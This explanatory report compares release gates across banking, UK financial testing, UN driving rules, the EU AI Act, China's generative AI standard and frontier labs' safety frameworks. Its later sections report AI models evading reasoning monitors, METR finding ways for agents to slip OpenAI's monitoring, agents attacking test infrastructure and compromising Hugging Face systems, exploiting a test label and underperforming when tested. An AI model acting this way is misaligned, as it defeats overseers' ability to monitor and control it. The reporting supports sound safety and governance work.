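How much a plan weakens review probably depends on the kind of change. Making an imaging system 20% faster doesn't change its task, and a test on enough stored images can show whether it is still as accurate. Replacing the language model behind a summariser can change many behaviours at once, and NHS England's scores missed a new disease. Passing a test on stored data would be a reasonable condition for starting a supervised trial of that kind of change, but weak grounds for releasing the new version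 to every hospital.

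## Release gates in banking, road vehicles and general AI law

Medical regulators usually review a device before it goes on sale. Banks mostly check their own models, makers of self-driving cars have to convince a national authority, and the EU lets most developers of high-risk AI systems assess their own products. The table compares five sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who runs the test | Baseline or threshold | Who can block release | Known results |
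|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on bank models | The bank's reviewers or outside experts | Limits that the bank sets for itself | People inside the bank | Banks don't have to publish any under the guidance |
| AI Live Testing (UK) | The firm, with help from the regulator | No common pass mark | The firm, though the regulator keeps its usual powers | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer, with checks by the authority | A competent and careful human driver | The national approval authority, where one exists | None, because the rules are not yet in force |
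| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer | "Appropriate" accuracy, with thresholds that the developer sets in advance | The developer, an outside assessor for some systems, and market authorities | None, because the duties start in December 2027 |
| China's generative AI standard | The provider, an outside tester or the authorities | Fixed pass rates, such as 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks | The authority that registers the service | Lists of registered services, without their scores |

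### US guidance on bank models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies said banks should have each model validated by people who had no part in building it and no stake in its approval, give control staff the authority to restrict a model's use, and review each model at least once a year.

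On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Suppose a bank wants to replace the model that predicts which borrowers will default. Under the guidance, the work would go roughly like this:

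1. The developers write down what the model is for, then test it on loans they didn't use to build it, including loans from a later period.
2. Reviewers examine the data and assumptions, compare the model with other models, and check its predictions against what borrowers actually did.
3. If the errors exceed the bank's own limits, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.
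4. After release, the bank keeps checking whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less accurate.

Bankers often call the alternative in step 2 a challenger model. Unlike the X-ray test, this comparison lacks some outcomes, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the current model turned down an applicant whom the challenger would have accepted, the bank doesn't learn which decision was right. The comparison therefore wouldn't show that a challenger was better at spotting reliable borrowers among the rejected applicants.

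How much testing a model gets depends on its purpose and how much money is at stake. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes. The classification is therefore a gate itself, and a bank in a hurry could be tempted to call a model immaterial when it isn't. Under the guidance, banks should also consider their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can go wrong at the same time.

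Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows an exception for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For instance, it might let an unvalidated fraud model hold suspicious payments for human review but not reject them. This exception resembles the hospital group's override but has no named approver or expiry date.

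The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. That gives a small team more freedom to use the reviewers it has, and also makes it easier for a bank to choose reviewers who work closely with the developers.

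Supervisors don't approve each model under this guidance, and they have weakened their leverage by stating that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking practices, but by then the model may have been in use for years. The bank therefore decides whether to block a particular release.

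The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. If a bank used an agent like the booking agent to move money instead of appointments, only the bank's general risk controls would apply, even though the agent's mistakes could take effect immediately. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

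The guidance doesn't call for banks to publish their validation results, so outsiders can't tell how many models fail or whether the models that pass perform better.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, takes a more hands-on approach with a small number of volunteer firms. In AI Live Testing, which began in October 2025, these firms try out AI services in real-world conditions. The regulator supports and oversees the tests, and a company called Advai provides technical help, according to Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit.

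Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* names seven firms in the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. They were exploring uses such as giving financial advice and helping customers resolve debts. The second cohort started in April 2026. Its projects include AI agents that make payments and systems that detect money laundering, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026).

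A summary by Reg Monitoring divides the programme into three phases. The FCA and the firm first establish what the system does, then examine the firm's framework for testing and controlling it, and then test the system. The second phase is a sensible precaution because a firm could otherwise collect a lot of reassuring data from a poor test.

The programme is closer to a supervised trial than to a release gate. Towers wants to help firms get past "POC paralysis", in which they build a proof of concept but never put it into use. A regulator with that aim may give useful advice, but blocking products isn't its main purpose.

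There are few findings so far. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation, which Financial Reporter expects in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA (2026) also promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of 2026. The FCA has reported a 49% rise in applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, but that figure measures demand for the regulator's help and doesn't show whether the help made any product safer. Even the full evaluation will cover a small group of firms that applied and that the FCA selected, so it may show which test methods are practical without showing how AI performs across the industry.

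### Automated driving under UN rules

In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted common rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries regulate cars differently. In Europe, Japan and elsewhere, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and countries in the same UN agreement recognise one another's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later.

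The text for the first group, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) sought public comments on a draft of the other text to help the government decide its position.

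According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This baseline is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules don't reduce this to a single performance figure. Instead, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's representative explains in session records from GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria.

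An approval combines several kinds of evidence:

- **Audit:** assessors check how the company finds hazards, controls changes to its software and responds to incidents.
- **Simulation:** the system drives through many virtual situations, including ones too dangerous to stage.
- **Track tests:** a real vehicle meets staged hazards, such as a dummy pedestrian.
- **Road tests:** the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic, where things happen that nobody planned.
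- **Monitoring:** after release, the manufacturer reports serious incidents to the authority.

Slides on CIRCABC, a document-sharing site used by EU institutions, show a similar sequence for European approvals of new technology. Assessors verify the simulation tool, then move on to tests on a track and public roads before the final decision.

The authority doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's choice of tests. In a proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission describes how an assessor selects scenarios for confirmatory testing based on what the system does, where it is designed to drive and what the safety case claims. For example, an assessor might pick a wet road at dusk if the manufacturer claims that the car can handle one. These scenarios serve much the same purpose as certification data if the manufacturer doesn't know them in advance.

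#### A numerical criterion

The EU's approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 2022, give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative level of acceptable risk. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport.

Road tests alone can't demonstrate such a low rate before release. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need

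3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

of driving without a single death to put the 95% upper bound at 10⁻⁷. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years. Any important change to the software during that time would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still counted.

Manufacturers can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths, such as minor collisions and hard braking. They can also simulate rare situations thousands of times. To rely on these methods, they have to show how minor incidents relate to fatal ones and that the simulator is accurate.

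#### Showing that the simulator is credible

The EU rules contain criteria for judging results from simulators. So does a UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, which has an annex on the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the software around it. The approach looks at five properties:

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator represent, and what can't it? | It models rain on the road but not on the camera lens |
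| Accuracy | How closely do its results match measurements? | Simulated and real braking distances agree |
| Correctness | Are the code and calculations sound? | A smaller time step gives the same result |
| Usability | Do the people running it know how to use it? | Staff have training on this version |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this system and these roads? | A motorway simulator isn't used for city junctions |

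The manufacturer checks the simulator's accuracy by running the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator. Suppose the team sets a permitted error of 0.3 metres in advance, and a car braking for a dummy pedestrian stops 2.0 metres away on the track but 2.6 metres away in the simulator. The simulator fails for this manoeuvre because the difference is 0.6 metres. The direction of the error also matters, because this simulator makes the car look safer than it is.

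The team repeats the comparison at different speeds and in different conditions, and estimates how uncertain each result is. It can then use the simulator to fill in the cases between those it has checked. A simulator that matches the track at 30 and 50 km/h is probably reliable at 40, but the match is much weaker evidence that it is reliable at 90. The situations that matter most are often too dangerous to reproduce with a real car, so the team still has to extrapolate to some extent. These comparisons could raise the CARLA example's grade for transfer, in Singh and colleagues' terms, from Weak.

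Negotiators were still refining these requirements in mid-2026. A June proposal, also titled *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The EU Joint Research Centre's guidance on the European rules includes an appendix on credibility (JRC). The common UN guidance was still a draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

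Without settled guidance, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. This also affects other countries, because they recognise the approval. In the January 2026 session, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere would also have certain powers in the draft regulation. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would have them. A manufacturer would therefore have some reason to apply wherever it expected the easiest review.

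### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across many fields. Its strictest product rules cover high-risk systems, including AI for recruitment and credit scoring and safety components of some regulated products. The bank's default model could therefore be subject to binding duties in the EU but only voluntary guidance in the United States.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In practice, a developer has to:

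- state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use;
- make the system resilient to errors and faults, for instance with a backup;
- prevent harmful feedback loops if the system keeps learning after release;
- protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

The Act does not define "appropriate", so the developer chooses the measures and thresholds before testing. For most of the listed uses, the developer also assesses whether the system complies, without an outside examiner. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an independent assessment. After release, national market authorities can demand corrections or order a system off the market.

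These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, nobody can say how the authorities will interpret "appropriate". The Act's duties for general-purpose models follow a different timetable.

#### Sandboxes and real-world tests

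The same amendment gave member states until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. In the sandbox, a developer and an authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance while the developer builds, trains or tests the system. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds serious risks and no effective way to reduce them. Article 58 covers the details, such as who may apply.

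Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain projects in the public interest, such as detecting disease. The data must stay in a separate, isolated and protected environment, so a legal sandbox used this way must also be a sandbox in the technical sense.

Before a developer releases a model trained on such data, somebody has to check whether the model reveals anything about the people in the data. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, warn that a failed attempt to identify someone may mean only that the test was too weak. In their example, a test raises a false alarm on 0.1% of records. A model trained on 1,000 records would then produce about one flag without leaking anything, so a few extra flags from a real leak could pass for chance. They want testers to try the method first on cases where the answer is known,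 as with the positive control for attack tests, and then report the smallest leak it can detect.

Article 60 allows real-world tests outside a sandbox. The developer submits a plan to the market authority for approval and may normally test for up to six months, which can be extended once by up to another six. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, a recruiter could test an AI system that ranks applicants, but would need a way to reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected.

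A developer that completes a sandbox gets written proof of what it did there and an exit report from the authority. Assessors must take these documents into account favourably in the compliance assessment, but the documents don't replace that assessment. The sandbox may have covered only one question, such as whether the developer may use certain data, and the product may have changed since.

A developer that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but remains liable for harm to other people during the tests. When a vendor advertises that its product went through an EU sandbox, a buyer should ask to see the exit report and check which version of the product it covers. The report is published only if both the developer and the authority agree.

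### China's fixed pass rates

China specifies numerical requirements in much more detail. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

The standard's 31 risks include some familiar from other countries, such as discrimination, defamation and privacy violations, and political ones, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. A high score therefore reflects compliance with Chinese political rules as well as safety.

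The provider builds three banks of test questions and updates each at least once a month:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

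The last two tests complement each other, as sensitivity and specificity do. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the second test but fail the third. The bank of questions to answer must include China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't comply by making its model avoid those subjects.

Providers must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable for each type of data, such as text or images. A software check of at least 10% of the data must find 98% acceptable.

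Fixed numbers make it easy to see whether a provider met the standard, and they prevent the provider from lowering its threshold after a bad result. But the pass rates apply to the measured scores, with no allowance for chance. A model whose true rate of safe answers is 89% would score at least 90% on a sample of 1,000 about 17% of the time. To be reasonably sure the true rate exceeds 90%, a tester would want about 916 safe answers instead of 900.

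The rates are also averages over all the risks. The main bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 has 20 questions on a risk, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model may wrongly answer up to 15 questions in all, so it could get all 12 wrong and still pass. The hospital group's blocked candidate would have met a 90% rule of this kind, since its average sensitivity was 0.908 despite the failure at hospital D.

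Finally, the provider writes its own test questions. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If the provider drew its test questions from that bank, the score would partly measure how well the model had learned the answers. Outside evaluators and the authorities can also use the standard, and their tests would give stronger evidence if the developer had never seen the questions.

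Providers need a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important updates, but the new version doesn't have to score as well as the old one. A service whose share of unsafe answers rose from 2% to 9% would still pass.

The standard affects registration indirectly. The "/T" in its number marks it as recommended, which its catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), confirms, and most of the test procedure is in an appendix labelled "for reference". But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that can shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard supports that registration, according to its introduction. A provider that misses the standard's pass rates would probably struggle to register, and meeting them does not replace the authority's decision.

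It is hard to know how strictly officials apply the numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the standard's tougher measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. The authorities publish lists of registered services without their test scores, so users can't tell whether a service scored 90% or 99%.

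## Testing general-purpose models before release

The X-ray candidate does one job, so the hospital group can test it by counting its mistakes. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write software in one conversation and explain a tax form in the next, so no single score covers everything it does. Its developer also has to find out how much the model could help someone who wants to do harm, such as a person trying to make a biological weapon.

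### Why these models are harder to gate

Developers run old and new models on the same tasks, but they keep changing the tasks and the graders, which makes the previous model an awkward baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable. OpenAI also dropped two older cybersecurity tests because recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative.

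When a test measures a dangerous ability, a high score counts against release, so different testing mistakes matter. A missing file that lowers the X-ray candidate's score is likely to cause a false block. In a test of whether a model can break into a bank's computers, the same mistake makes the model look harmless and is likely to cause a false release.

The score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw the ability out. Testers can rewrite the prompts, add tools, allow longer runs or train the model further. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because others might get more out of the model. Even good elicitation can't rule out harms too rare to appear in a practical number of trials, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

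### How laboratories turn results into decisions

The largest developers have written safety frameworks that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Part of the last column relies on a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

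| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Abilities that trigger action | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | "Critical capability levels" for several severe risks |
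| What must follow | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | The company's own planned protections; stricter ones are recommendations for the whole industry | A documented safety case |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | An internal governance body |

In every case the company judges its own model. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but faults it for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

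Sandbox tests cannot fully measure some of the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. The company could test parts of the first condition, but it would have to judge the second from trends across the field.

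Under its policy, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it is about to release a model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the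 pace.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

Both policies make a company's gate depend partly on its least careful rival. Anthropic limits this in two ways. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it also commits to delaying until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

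Legal duties have brought back at least one risk that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework. In 2025, the company moved political manipulation out of that framework and into its terms of service. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets Californian and EU rules, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over AI.

### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

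OpenAI ran four tests to see whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help with known biological threats. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, which lowered its score even though it might have been able to answer them. OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
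| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are based on human experts' scores. Three are roughly the 80th percentile among experts, and the 80% in the third row is the consensus score of a group of experts. Astra exceeded two thresholds before the adjustment and three after it. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The developer here assumes the worse case unless the results clearly contradict it, whereas under the hospital group's profile the candidate must be shown to be good enough.

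Another four tests checked whether Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Astra scored below all four thresholds. It came closest in predicting how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says the three new ones were difficult to set, so the finding that Astra is not Critical rests partly on the judgement of its staff and the 14 outside experts it surveyed.

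A test that OpenAI has retired had a leak like those described earlier. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true".

Cybersecurity concerns delayed the release. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

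OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) show what each finding led to.

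| Date in 2026 | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Early tests can't rule out the Critical level | Pause internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | More evidence of good behaviour is needed | Keep the largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | The new security requirements are in place | Restart that run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first |
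| 3 September | The safeguards are sufficient | Release Astra |

A separate incident had already led to a two-week pause in some training. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that the test environments needed better isolation.

Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often, restricted accounts it considered risky and added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task. On one set of attacks meant to get cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran tests in a simulated environment that deliberately gave models chances to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

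The gate had a written definition of "Critical", so outsiders can compare the evidence with that definition. OpenAI also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure that would have blocked Astra's release. A refusal rate of 91.5% could be sufficient if the other protections catch most of the harmful requests that get through, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a rate of 85% would have changed the decision.

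### What outside testers can see and do

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring. Several of OpenAI's safeguards rely on reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. AISI found that Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out any reasoning. Astra solved half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. When told to control what appeared in its reasoning, Astra succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol.

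These results bear directly on the release decision, but AISI did not have time to finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model really evades monitors. AISI also had incomplete access to summaries of Astra's reasoning, which it had planned to use for monitoring in its cybersecurity tests. Up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

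Testers' access to a model can matter as much as the time they have to test it. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without the usual refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous answers. A tester who can use only the public product learns how well the protections work, but may learn little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

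Among the models covered in the post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had the longest well-documented period of outside access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received it on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and spent about three of those weeks on active testing. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations.

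In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024, CAISI and AISI, then under earlier names, published their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The report appeared about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late for the public to use it in judging the decision to release.

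Neither institute can block a release. They can tell a developer what they found, and their governments can act on it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs US export controls, so its findings could reach officials who have the power to stop a model.

Outside testers can also examine the safeguards instead of the model. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports on three weeks of testing by two researchers, one from Redwood Research, who had deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. They also found that when the testing began, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns by trial and error), a gap that testing Astra's answers would not have revealed.

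### The law and politics as of December 2026

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

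It is unclear whether test results prompted these interventions. The post *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the export controls on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, as an example of holding a model back until it passes safety tests. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without it, a developer can't know which result would lead to a block, and nobody else can check whether the government treats companies the same way.

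California relies on disclosure. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar laws. A developer could break SB 53 by ignoring its own framework, but the law sets no pass mark and doesn't let California stop a release because of a bad score.

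The EU goes further. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can ultimately order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who follow it decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the Commission a report on each model, but they don't have to wait for approval before releasing it.

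Outside auditors are the newest requirement. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

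| Event or rule | What triggered it, so far as is known | Who can block or did |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of Astra and limits on its use | Test results and, for part of the pause, a security incident | OpenAI |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Unclear | The Commerce Department |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | A government request, for unclear reasons | OpenAI, at the government's request |
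| SB 53 | Legislation, not a result for any one model | Nobody, on the basis of a test score |
| EU duties | Legislation, not a result for any one model | The European Commission |
| Auditors by 31 December | A political agreement | Nobody, as far as the announced terms show |

### Arguments for and against binding gates

The companies' own policies are one of the best arguments for a binding gate. If Anthropic can't promise to hold back while its rivals go ahead, a rule that holds all of them back would remove the problem. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal use.

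Critics can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough. OpenAI's preliminary biology thresholds would be a weak basis for a legal ban. According to the Carnegie report, lawmakers who write a rule too early could entrench bad methods, while those who wait for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A blocked model also can't help anyone, including the security teams that would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

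Government discretion carries its own risk, as the secrecy around the US framework shows. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power to block, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh their own profits against other people's risks.

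Passing an official test should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. Otherwise, a developer that knew of a fault the test had missed would have less reason to fix it. Amodei argues that companies that comply with safety rules should still face ordinary liability. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply that criticizes much else in Amodei's essay.

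The gates described so far mostly control public release, but a model can do damage earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse an unreleased model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal it. A company that delays public release but uses the model to build the next one avoids only some of these risks. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely as coding agents.

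### A waiting period before internal use

Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes making every developer wait. The rule would work like this:

1. The developer saves a version of the model during training, called a checkpoint, and sends its hash to an auditor.
2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
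3. After that, they may use it for other work.

If the developer files a checkpoint's hash on 1 March and the wait is 10 days, staff can use that checkpoint from 11 March. A version trained for another week needs its own wait.

The rule would cover a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Training could continue during the wait. Wang chose not to block training because doing so would lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because research ideas would accumulate and cause a sudden jump in ability later.

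Amodei's version is longer but narrower. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Much of the criticism is that such waits are too short to slow AI development much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

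Lifland's figures also suggest that which step a rule delays can matter more than the length of the delay. In the same model, delaying the first stage of an AI system's training by six weeks postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, while a repeated 14-day wait before internal use postpones the automation of research by about two weeks.

These estimates measure only the delay from a waiting period, which also gives testers time to find faults. Wang's starting figure of ten calendar days looks too low for that purpose. It is about a third of the four weeks described as appropriate in the EU's code, and Wang expects some problems, such as those in large groups of agents, to take longer to appear.

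The rule could also be hard to apply. The developer would be the first to judge whether a model is "substantially more capable", and Wang has not decided what the penalty for a wrong judgement should be. The wait would also keep the best model from the company's own security staff, even though OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. The emergency exception would help staff respond to an attack but not prepare for one.

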